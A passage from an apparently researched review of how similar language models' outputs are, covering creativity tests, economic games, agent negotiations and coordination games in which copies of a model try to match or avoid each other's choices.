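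The choice of time as a topic also favored a finding of low diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, including love, travel and the Internet, and time produced the least varied replies of the twelve by the original paper's measure of repetition within a model. Across all the topics, the most common idea made up about 48% of the replies that the labeling model could classify.

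Their second criticism concerns the reference point for all of the similarity figures. A reply about a new religion and a reply about oxygen in the atmosphere differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so they score near zero whoever wrote them. Replies to the same request share all three, whether or not they express the same idea. The better reference is a pair of replies to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in the original data by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence.

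Some of the effect remains. In the original paper, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But those pairs were repeated replies from the same model. The averages between different models, 0.71 to 0.82, start at about the level of pairs with different ideas, so they are weaker evidence that different models produce the same ideas. The river labels are stronger evidence of this, but only for one topic.

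The count of models among the most similar replies has a similar problem. In the original study, the 50 most similar of the 1,250 replies to a request came from about eight models on average. If the models' replies were indistinguishable, the 50 would come from about 22 models, and if each model had a style entirely its own, they would all come from one. Eight lies between the two, and it's difficult to say more without knowing what a varied group of writers would produce.

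The original study has no human baseline. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so people's answers might cluster on that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small pilot on three prompts, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of the "human" submissions, which the researchers left out.

### Creativity tests with human participants

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and 22 models three standard creativity tests. One was to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. Another was to start from a word such as "candle" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each being whatever the previous one brought to mind. The last was to list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

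For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different company, so it compares different models with different people. They measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, where a lower number means more similar answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
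| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on average on two tests and slightly lower on the word chains. Someone who judged one answer at a time would have no reason to suspect that different models gave similar answers.

Format could explain some of the gap, since models tend to phrase things alike. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the models' answers were about as short as people's, then repeated the analysis using only one-word uses. The distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The models' answers were still clearly more alike than people's, but the gap halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. Single words give an embedding less information, so this doesn't prove that half of the original gap came from format, but it suggests that format matters more than Wenger and Kenett's conclusion implies.

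Using models from different companies barely increased diversity. Five versions of Llama had an average distance of 0.441 on the object test, compared with 0.445 for models from separate companies. A system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) asked for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score. This raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human distance of 0.738.

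The participants were online workers who might have used chatbots. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious entries and compared the rest with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots came into wide use around 2022. The earlier answers varied somewhat more on the object test and somewhat less on the other two. Undetected chatbot use would mainly make the human answers look too uniform, so it's unlikely to have produced the gap in diversity between people and models.

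They avoided stories on purpose, because shared habits of phrasing can make two stories look similar even when the content differs. This also makes the evidence on stories harder to interpret. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which models reused plot elements and wrote fluent short stories that scored below people's on novelty, surprise and diversity. It also cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser on writers who could use AI-generated ideas. Evaluators rated those writers' stories as more creative than the stories of people working alone, but the stories were also more similar to one another. The experiment used a single model, so it can't show whether the stories would have been as similar if the writers had used different models.

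### Thirteen languages, and a reversal in Basque

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 23 open models 30 prompts in each of 13 languages and collected 50 replies to each prompt from every model. The human answers came from a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, with about three people answering each prompt.

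Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The gap between models and people is therefore 0.200 when one model is compared with many people, but 0.093 when different models are compared with different people. This reduction is about as large as in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than two people, and the other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

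In 12 of the 13 languages, different models' answers were more alike than different people's. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than the models', and the difference was statistically significant. Repeated replies from one model in Basque were still slightly more alike than people's answers on average, but the gap was only 0.076, the smallest of any language, compared with 0.270 in Russian.

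Incoherent writing may account for part of the Basque result, since garbled text lowers similarity without adding ideas, but it doesn't appear to be the whole explanation. Davey and colleagues measured how well each model translated into each language. The better a model translated into a language, the more repetitive it was in that language compared with humans. This association held after they excluded cases where a model often failed to reply in the right language. Basque is among the three languages that the models translated into worst, so the exception might disappear as models improve at it. But it is also the only language in the sample with few training resources, and its prompts were not translations of the prompts in other languages, so differences in topic could affect the result.

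Length is a concern here too, because the models' replies averaged about four times as many characters as the people's. Cutting every reply to 500 characters hardly changed the gap, even under a measure that counts the four-character sequences two replies share instead of using embeddings. But these checks cover only repeated replies from one model. The fairer comparison, between different models and different people, uses a single embedding program and doesn't include these checks.

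Low variety can also affect the facts that readers encounter. Parikh cites a 2025 comparison by Dustin Wright and colleagues, which found that each of 27 models offered a narrower range of factual claims than a web search. The comparison is uneven because search results bring together pages by many authors, but it is relevant to people who now ask a chatbot instead of searching. A narrower range isn't necessarily less accurate, since it may leave out errors as well as worthwhile minority views.

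### Whether newer models are more alike

The two studies that follow models over several years don't fully agree. Patel and colleagues gave the object-uses test and the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine successive periods and measured the distance between models from different providers within each period. On the object-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the open-ended requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

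To check that no single model produced the trend, the study repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random for each provider in each period. The trend was downward every time. But the change on the open-ended requests is very small, and the early periods contain few models. Answer length could also affect the object test, because the program computes one embedding for a model's whole list of uses. In Wenger and Kenett's study, a prompt that led to wordier answers also made the models look more alike, so a change in how much newer models write could explain some of the decline. Without human answers to the same prompts, the trend analysis can't show how the models' variety compares with people's.

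Parikh found a less consistent pattern. Answers became more conventional over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 2.06 bits and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24. Claude models also became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census, but several later ones were less conventional again. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed low at 1.35. DeepSeek's scores rose from 1.61 for one version of V3 to 3.23 for V3.2, then fell to 1.81 for V4 Pro. Across all six developers, later models were somewhat more conventional, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once Parikh compared models of similar size.

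The two studies also use different comparison groups. Patel and colleagues compare models with others from the same period, whereas Parikh compares each model with the whole panel, old and new. If every developer's latest model switched from "oak" to "birch", the first method would show no loss of agreement, but the second would score all of them as unconventional. This difference probably explains little of the disagreement between the studies, since the census rankings barely changed when Parikh gave each era equal weight in the panel. The difference in tasks may matter more, because a developer can change how a model writes a list of ideas without changing which tree it names.

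## Choices in economic games

Every choice in an economic game has a payoff. The choice is usually a number or one of two actions, so it is as easy to score as a single word. Economists have run the same few games with people for decades, so there is a firmer human baseline for models' choices than for their stories and metaphors.

Four games come up repeatedly:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a second player, who has no say. Some people give nothing, and others give half.
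- In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. People offer about 40% on average.
- In the trust game, an investor sends money to a banker. The amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return. Investors send about half of their money on average, and bankers return about 37% of what they receive.
- In the public goods game, each of four players puts any part of their money into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the pot. A dollar in the pot brings the group two dollars but its contributor only 50 cents. People contribute about 38% on average.

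These averages come from reviews of human experiments cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Individual choices vary considerably. Investors in the trust game, for instance, tend to send either a lot or very little.

### Tight clusters around fairness

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each role in six games 30 times. They compared the models' choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on a teaching platform. GPT-4 offered exactly half in every run of the dictator and ultimatum games. A significant share of people chose the selfish option of giving, returning or contributing nothing, but neither model ever did. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting pays the individual more whatever the other does. GPT-3.5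 cooperated in 77% of first rounds and GPT-4 in 92%, compared with 45% of people.

Mei and colleagues tested chatbots by drawing one choice from the model and one from a random person, then checking which was more common among people. GPT-4's choice was more common 45% of the time and less common 31% of the time, with ties in the rest, so GPT-4 passed. But they point out that the test rewards uniformity, because a model that always makes the most common human choice can only win or tie. They also caution that they compared repeated runs of each chatbot with single choices by many people.

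Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave*, repeated the games 50 times with the leading models of five companies. To describe what the players seemed to want, they used a formula from the earlier study:

U = [b × (own payoff)^r + (1 − b) × (partner's payoff)^r]^(1/r)

Here b is the weight on one's own payoff, from 0 for a selfless player to 1 for a selfish one, and r sets how strongly the player dislikes uneven splits. The models' choices fitted best at b = 0.5 and people's at b = 0.6. With r = 1/2, that difference is enough to raise the amount a dictator keeps out of $100 from $50 to about $69.

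Each model's choices clustered tightly, but different models sometimes clustered around different values. Most models offered half in the dictator game, while Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered $90 or more out of $100 in the ultimatum game. The models differed most in the bomb risk game, where a player opens any number of 100 boxes, earns money for each and loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 mostly opened 50, which gives the highest expected payoff. GPT-4o opened 14 on average, and Gemini opened 35.

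How much variety mixing models adds depends on the game. In the box-opening game, if GPT-4o always opened 14 boxes, Gemini 35, and Llama and Mistral 50, no single model would vary, but the four together would have a standard deviation of about 15 boxes. In the trust game, mixing them would add almost nothing, because the models typically invested about $50 of their $100, while many people invested everything.

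In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama, Mistral and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cooperated, and Gemini cooperated 60% of the time. Two different models from this group make the same choice 80% of the time on average, because the three pairs without Gemini always agree and the three pairs with Gemini agree 60% of the time. Two people agree about 50% of the time. The four models together are therefore much less varied than people, though more varied than any of the three that always cooperated. Gemini's own runs agree with each other 52% of the time, which is close to the human figure.

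### The 11–20 game

The classic games may appear so often in training data that models partly reproduce the human results from memory. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a less famous game. The models tested could state the rules of better-known games that measure the same kind of reasoning, but not the rules of this one.

Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Economists use the game to measure level-k reasoning, where k counts how many steps ahead a player thinks:

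- A level-0 player asks for 20, the largest guaranteed amount.
- A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20, asks for 19 and hopes to collect 39.
- A level-2 player expects 19, asks for 18 and hopes for 38.
- A level-3 player expects 18, asks for 17 and hopes for 37.

People typically ask for 17. No single request can be right for everyone, because if all players asked for 17, each would do better with 16. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, players have to randomize, asking for 20 with probability 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Each of these requests then earns 20 shekels on average. For example, asking for 19 pays 19 plus a 5% chance of another 20.

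Two players who follow this strategy make the same request only 20% of the time, and the effective number of requests is 5. Perfectly rational players would therefore vary, and a model that always makes the same request can't be said to have found the right answer. (The game still differs from one in which the only aim is to match or avoid the other player, since a higher request pays more in itself.)

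Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024 and compared them with 108 people. The more advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19, about two levels below people, and some made the same request in over 98% of sessions. The exception was GPT-3.5, whose requests covered every level and varied more than people's did.

The models also reacted oddly to changes in the game's rules, language and prompt. In one variant, a request for 20 earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which leads people to choose 19 more often. GPT-3.5's requests moved toward 12, while those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change. In another variant, people's requests stayed about the same, but GPT-3.5's and Claude 3 Sonnet's shifted markedly. Translating the unchanged rules into Chinese made GPT-4's reasoning shallower. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a "rational" or "human" player made its requests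 less varied and moved them to levels that people rarely use.

As with GPT-3.5's political answers, a model that makes the same choice every time under one prompt may choose differently when the prompt is reworded. A study that uses one fixed prompt may therefore overstate how similar the model's decisions would be across users who phrase things differently. But this variety may not appear in practice, because a company can run thousands of agents on the same instructions.

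### Ultimatum offers from newer models

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, several of them from 2025. They copied an experiment from villages in Northeast India with stakes from 20 rupees to 20,000 (about 1,600 hours of local wages), and added a stake of 200,000. Each model answered 150 times in every condition.

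| | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

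Average offers differ between models, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Two Gemini models one generation apart differ by 36 points. In the ultimatum game (right-hand column), a responder can punish a low offer by rejecting it, so a player who cares about money should offer at least as much as in the dictator game, but half of the models offered less.

The instructions probably widened the differences. They include a hint that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most. After reading this, people offered 19%, far below the usual 40%, so human choices also depend on wording. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved much as the hint suggests, while GPT-5.1 stayed close to an even split.

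Models with different defaults can still shift in the same direction. When the prompt mentioned existing wealth of 493 rupees, nine of the ten models offered less, though three of them only very slightly. Wealth had no significant effect on people's offers. The models responded less uniformly to the size of the stake. People offered a smaller share as the stake grew, but among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily.

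*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also finds large differences between models. Only one of twelve models matched the average human ultimatum offer, and none matched people's giving in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where human studies report cooperation rates between 20% and 50%, every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated. A mixture of such models could match the human average even if no model in it behaved like a typical group of people.

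In the same benchmark, models played the public goods game over several rounds. Eight of eleven began with contributions close to people's, but none was close by the final round. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven models contributed more, three contributed exactly as much at the end as at the start, and only one contributed less.

How often a model cooperates can depend heavily on which company made it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, four Anthropic models had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models had rates between 1.5% and 6.3%. Pairing an Anthropic model with one of these OpenAI models would therefore give a much wider range of behavior than pairing it with another Anthropic model. In games that test competitive skill, models from different companies played much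 more alike. The paper attributes this similarity to the logic and mathematics that all of them learn in pretraining, and the differences in cooperation to choices each company makes later.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 two-player games with different payoffs. Llama's cooperation rates across the games correlated at 0.89 with people's, without personas. This close match appeared only after the researchers guided the model through the reasoning and used a second model to filter out illogical replies. With a plain question, Llama's choices looked almost random.

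A model can match the human cooperation rate without reproducing the different types of people behind it. A 50% rate can come from a population in which half always cooperate and half never do, or from a single model that cooperates at random half the time. The human experiment sorted its participants into types, including 30% who tried to come out ahead of their opponent and 17% who always cooperated.

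### Setting prices and ordering stock

Repeated business decisions show how much a model varies from round to round, as well as how much models differ from each other. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller can set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. If it falls between the top two bids, the winner pays the reserve instead.

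Each of three models played 40 sellers for 60 rounds, with personas taken from real participants. The last column below shows the study's entropies converted into effective numbers of prices.

| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Effective number of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 3 |

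Pooling the three models adds little variation. The variance of an equal mixture is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their averages, which here is 88.5 + 9.3 = 97.8. This gives a standard deviation of 9.9, less than half the human standard deviation. Individual people also varied more than individual agents did, so comparing one model with many people does not fully explain the gap.

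The models' average reserve prices were well below both of the prices that would in theory be most profitable, about 42 and 63 for the two sets of bidders in the experiment. The most profitable reserve price r satisfies 1 − F(r) = r × f(r), where F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at less than r and f(r) is the corresponding density. It does not depend on the number of bidders. The models still earned slightly more than people, because competition between bidders usually pushes the price up and a low reserve seldom prevents a sale.

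Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference. Telling the models to seek risk raised their prices, but the prices remained tightly clustered. Showing an agent 30 rounds of a real person's decisions and asking it to continue in the same way worked best. This roughly doubled the entropy of the agents' prices, but it was still lower than the entropy of people's prices.

Feng and colleagues found the same contrast in the newsvendor problem, where a seller orders newspapers before knowing the demand. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, and a paper costs $4 and sells for $10. The best order is 180, because one more paper would then have a 40% chance of selling for $10, which just covers its $4 cost. The models ordered close to the best quantity, while people's orders varied widely. Low diversity in this task mostly reflects shared competence, and more human-like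 variety would have lowered the models' expected profit.

### When users write the instructions

The strongest contrary evidence comes from bargaining. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota for them. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Other participants negotiated the same deal with each other. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's.

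Different users' instructions can lead to different outcomes even if the underlying model is perfectly consistent. Suppose one buyer tells their agent "never pay more than $19,500" and another says "settle quickly near the middle". If the seller's agent holds out for $20,000, the first buyer gets no deal and the second gets the car. Rerunning either negotiation would give the same result each time.

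In *Agentic Interactions*, differences among the prompts participants wrote for their AI agents accounted for 63% of the variation in results, according to notes on a talk by Imas that Bronevetsky (2026) posted online. Measured traits of the participants, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17%. These shares overlap, so they shouldn't be added. Switching to another AI model made little difference. All participants had the same financial goal, and users who want different things would presumably give their agents even more varied instructions.

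However, several features of the experiment favored variety. Participants wrote a whole strategy, while many real users would write only a sentence or two. They also saw examples of good and bad instructions and could test their agents as often as they liked. The human results used for comparison were unusually uniform, since people most often split the gain evenly. A wide spread of deals also isn't quite the same as a wide spread of choices, because each deal depends on two agents. According to Bronevetsky's notes, training agents to negotiate could reduce the effect of how users phrase their instructions.

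Instructions had much less influence in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to trade and how, and agents then bought and sold the employees' belongings. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. The choice of model mattered more, as Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $3.64 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

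The two experiments can be reconciled, because employees' asking prices carried over to their agents' deals but a request to be tough did not. Users may therefore need to specify prices, limits or a detailed strategy for the differences between users to show up in their agents' behavior. Where they leave these open, the model uses its defaults.

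## Matching and avoiding another player's choice

In most of the games above, a player's payoff depends partly on the choice itself. For example, a higher request or a lower offer can earn more. In the simplest coordination games, the payoff depends only on whether two players' choices match, so these games show most directly what players gain or lose by being alike.

### Focal points

In the best-known example, from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people who can't communicate each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and two players who flipped coins would win half the time. Real players do much better because most of them say heads. Schelling called an answer that stands out in this way a focal point. Heads is a good choice only because each player expects the other to think of it too.

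If the players instead win only by naming different sides, the focal point no longer helps. Avoiding it doesn't help much either, because a player who thinks "the other will say heads, so I'll say tails" loses if the other thinks the same thing. The players are in identical positions, so nothing determines which of them should say tails.

Ballestero and colleagues use both kinds of game to separate two sources of agreement. Players sometimes agree without any incentive to do so, because both think of the same answer first. When the players are algorithms, the researchers call this primary algorithmic monoculture. Strategic algorithmic monoculture is the change in agreement when players have a reason to think about what the other will choose and try to match or avoid it.

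### What agreement is worth

If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the agreement rate between two players is also their expected payoff:

payoff when the aim is to match = agreement rate

payoff when the aim is to differ = 1 − agreement rate

A player who chooses uniformly at random among n options wins the matching game with probability 1/n and the differing game with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the opponent does. No strategy can guarantee better odds, because every strategy has these same odds against an opponent who chooses at random. If the task is to name a month, random choice wins about 8% of matching games and 92% of differing games. In theory, differing is therefore much easier than matching when there are more than two options.

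Suppose two players both say heads 80% of the time and tails 20% of the time. They agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so they win 68% of matching games and 32% of differing games, compared with 50% of either if they flipped coins. If one player switched to saying tails 80% of the time, each would be as predictable as before, but they would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and win 68% of differing games.

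Players can avoid making the same choice by randomizing well or by being unlike each other. Two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt do neither, so they lose every game that requires different choices, though they win every game that requires matching ones.

The 80% figure is realistic, since about that share of people start with heads when they make up coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models, now old, to flip a fair coin. Llama 3 produced heads in all 660 flips at temperatures up to 1, and Llama 3.1 never produced tails even at 1.5. GPT-4 was closer to people, with 89% heads at temperature 1. Most of these models would have been very good at matching another player's choice in Schelling's game and very bad at avoiding it in the reverse game.

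### People and models under three instructions

Ballestero and colleagues recruited 301 Americans online in November 2025 and asked each 12 open questions, such as naming any city, color, month or positive number. About a third of the participants only had to give valid answers. Another third could earn a $1 bonus by matching another participant's answer to a randomly chosen question, and the rest could earn it by giving a different answer.

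The researchers asked 16 models from seven companies the same questions, 50 times per question in each condition. In the matching and differing conditions, the prompt described the other player as another language model and promised an unspecified reward. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, averaged over the questions.

| | Just pick | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
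| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to AI systems from separate vendors, since only 13 of the 120 possible pairs join two models from the same company. Two different models that try to match succeed 52% of the time, much more often than people do. When they try to differ, they fail 8% of the time, twice the human rate but far below the 27% for copies of the same model. Agents from several vendors therefore have much less trouble making different choices than copies do, provided that each agent knows it should choose differently. If nobody has told the agents that other agents' choices matter, which is presumably the usual case, the 36% in the first column applies instead.

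Only the matching and differing prompts in the table told the models to think thoroughly. When the researchers added this instruction to the picking prompt for the 14 models that were still available, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement across pairs fell from 35% to 26%. With equal instructions, the incentive to match therefore raises agreement by more than the table shows, and the incentive to differ lowers it by less.

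The gap between different models and people when they just pick also shrinks, from about 21 percentage points to 12. It's debatable which figure is fairer. The original prompt is closer to the one people received, which didn't tell them to think thoroughly, but the revised prompt is better for comparing conditions. The direction of the change is a little surprising, because reasoning before answering made models more conventional in Parikh's one-word census.

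The averages hide large differences between models. The incentive to differ did not reduce how often Gemma 3 27B agreed with its own copy, which was 92% of the time when just picking and 93% when trying to differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with its copy 61% of the time when just picking, 85% when trying to match, and 12% when trying to differ. Three models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed with their copies less when trying to match than when just picking. Thinking about the other player can evidently move a model away from an answer that both copies would have given anyway.

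### People and models have different focal points

Some of the models' answers changed in a way that habit can't explain. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers when the task was to pick a positive number, but 79% when it was to match another player's choice. The letter "e" was their fifth most common pick, but it became the most common in the matching task, at 50%. It is also the most frequent letter in English text, which makes it a natural choice for players trying to match.

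When trying to match another player's choice, people and models favored different answers. Half of the people choosing a city said New York, while models most often said Paris (53%). When choosing a month, 36% of people said November, while 51% of model answers were January. People probably chose November because their experiment took place on November 24, and the models' prompts did not include the date.

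A rough estimate based on the most common answers is that a person and a model choosing months would match about 16% of the time, compared with 22% for two people and 30% for two model answers drawn at random. Models' success at matching one another therefore does not predict their success with people.

### Sound reasoning that leads to the same answer

Models do poorly at avoiding another player's choice, even though most of them write down an appropriate strategy first. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the reasoning behind each answer. In the differing condition, the most common strategies were to choose an obscure answer, or an uncommon one that was not so obscure that another player looking for obscure answers would pick it. These strategies were 68 percentage points more common than in the picking condition, but agreement between copies fell by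 only 31 points.

Two similar players can struggle to avoid each other's choice because they follow the same sensible steps. When models tried to name a different month from the other player's, 30% of their answers were September, while the most common human answer, February, made up 17%. For shapes, the models' most common answer was the pentagon, at 20%. Similarly, Parikh found that a request for an unusual fruit mostly produced durian and rambutan. Players can rule out the obvious answers, but two similar players still need a way to choose differently among the rest.

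Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this the symmetry trap. In one of their tests, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a copy got a ball only if the other didn't reach for it in the same step. At temperature 0 the copies never finished the task, because after each collision both switched to the same new ball. Naming one copy Leader and the other Follower made no difference, since the names didn't specify which balls belonged to which copy.

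Asking each copy to predict the other's move helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. A copy that expects its partner to take the red ball switches to blue, but the partner makes the same prediction and also switches, so both predictions are wrong. When both copies had to reach for the same ball instead, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time.

### Lists, temperature, personas and information

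A shortage of answers doesn't explain why models fail to differ. Ballestero and colleagues had 14 models list 100 valid answers to each question, or every answer for months and letters, and then choose one from the list at random. Most models produced nearly complete lists.

When models chose from their lists, two copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time and two different models agreed 3% of the time. When the same models tried to differ without a list, the rates were 26% and 8%. The lists reduced agreement, but copies still agreed far more often than the roughly 2% expected from uniform random choices (1% on the ten questions with 100 answers, 4% on letters and 8% on months).

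When one copy of the model chose from a list and the other tried to differ in the ordinary way, the two agreed 4% of the time, the same rate as humans. So a single model can produce enough variety to match people, but this result depends on the two copies following different procedures, which someone would have to arrange in advance.

The researchers also tried three less elaborate changes:

- **Temperature.** For the ten models that still gave intelligible answers at extreme settings, the highest temperature lowered agreement between copies in all three conditions, and the lowest temperature raised it. A high temperature thus helped with differing and hurt matching. Even at the extremes, people remained better at differing and models at matching.
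- **Information about the other player.** Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its written reasoning a good deal but its choices very little. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching condition and fell by 2.0 in the differing condition. Describing the other player as a person made models slightly worse at differing, by 1.2 points.
- **Personas.** The researchers built 50 personas from the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. Agreement between runs of the same model moved closer to the human rate in every condition, but people were still significantly better at differing. Between different models, personas brought no improvement in differing and made matching worse.

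The last result suggests that personas mainly substitute for the variety that comes from using different vendors' models. A company that runs many copies of one model might gain something from personas, while a group of companies using different models would gain little.

### Matching when the options come in a list

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, first released in January 2026) tested matching on multiple-choice questions. It used an earlier experiment in which around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered 14 questions in each city. Participants picked an option, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to choose the same option as a partner.

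The study multiplies the agreement rate by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5. Seven open models, pooled, agreed more than people did when asked only to pick an option. When they tried to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

The Nottingham result changes when the scores are separated by model family. People scored 2.18 at matching, Llama models 2.50 and Qwen models 2.14. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched better than a mixture of families, so pooling the families probably explains part of the discrepancy. As in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, a model that can match a closely related model can't necessarily match another company's.

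The models' mistakes reflect which options were most salient to them. One question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match mostly chose money and scored 4.33, an agreement rate of 87%. Models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or 54%. When the options were the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people often chose 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

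Models also relied heavily on the order of the options, which fails when two players see the list in different orders, as they did here. More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option anyway. Open questions have no list to rely on, which may be one reason models matched so well in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues.

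A prompt about culture worked better. When Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham, matching scores rose to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen. On a question about times of the week, nearly every answer became "Saturday night", which was also the usual human choice. The prompt did less to help models match actual people. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with human ones lowered the Nottingham matching score by 0.87 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.49 with the cultural one.

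The same study includes a bargaining game in which players match by agreeing on how to divide several discs. The discs lie on a 9 × 9 board, where each player has a home square. The players separately assign every disc to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose 20% of its value. When GPT-oss-120B played against recorded human choices, the two sides together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. The model behaved much like a fixed rule that gives each disc to the player whose home square is nearer. So a model can divide things successfully when the players' positions distinguish them.

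In a final task, models guessed from terrain maps where 65 missing hikers would be found. Prompts about places that attract people reduced the average error by only 11 meters overall. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 classified as found near a landmark, the best prompt reduced the average error of 2,580 meters by 170 meters. The task has no second player, so it provides little evidence about coordination.

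### Newer models and larger groups

The models in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one newer model seems much better at choosing differently from the other player. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told 13 models that they were playing against a copy of themselves. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 being what the players would get in an equilibrium without any way to coordinate. In the game that rewards different choices, several small open models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

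This doesn't necessarily mean that copies of GPT-5.6 Luna behave less alike. Two players who use the same probabilities over two options agree at least half the time, so copies can hardly get such a high score unless something distinguishes them. The researchers set up the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If these numbers appeared in the prompts, the copies could use them to choose different options, for example with Player 1 taking the first. The prompts used by Ballestero and colleagues included no such cue.

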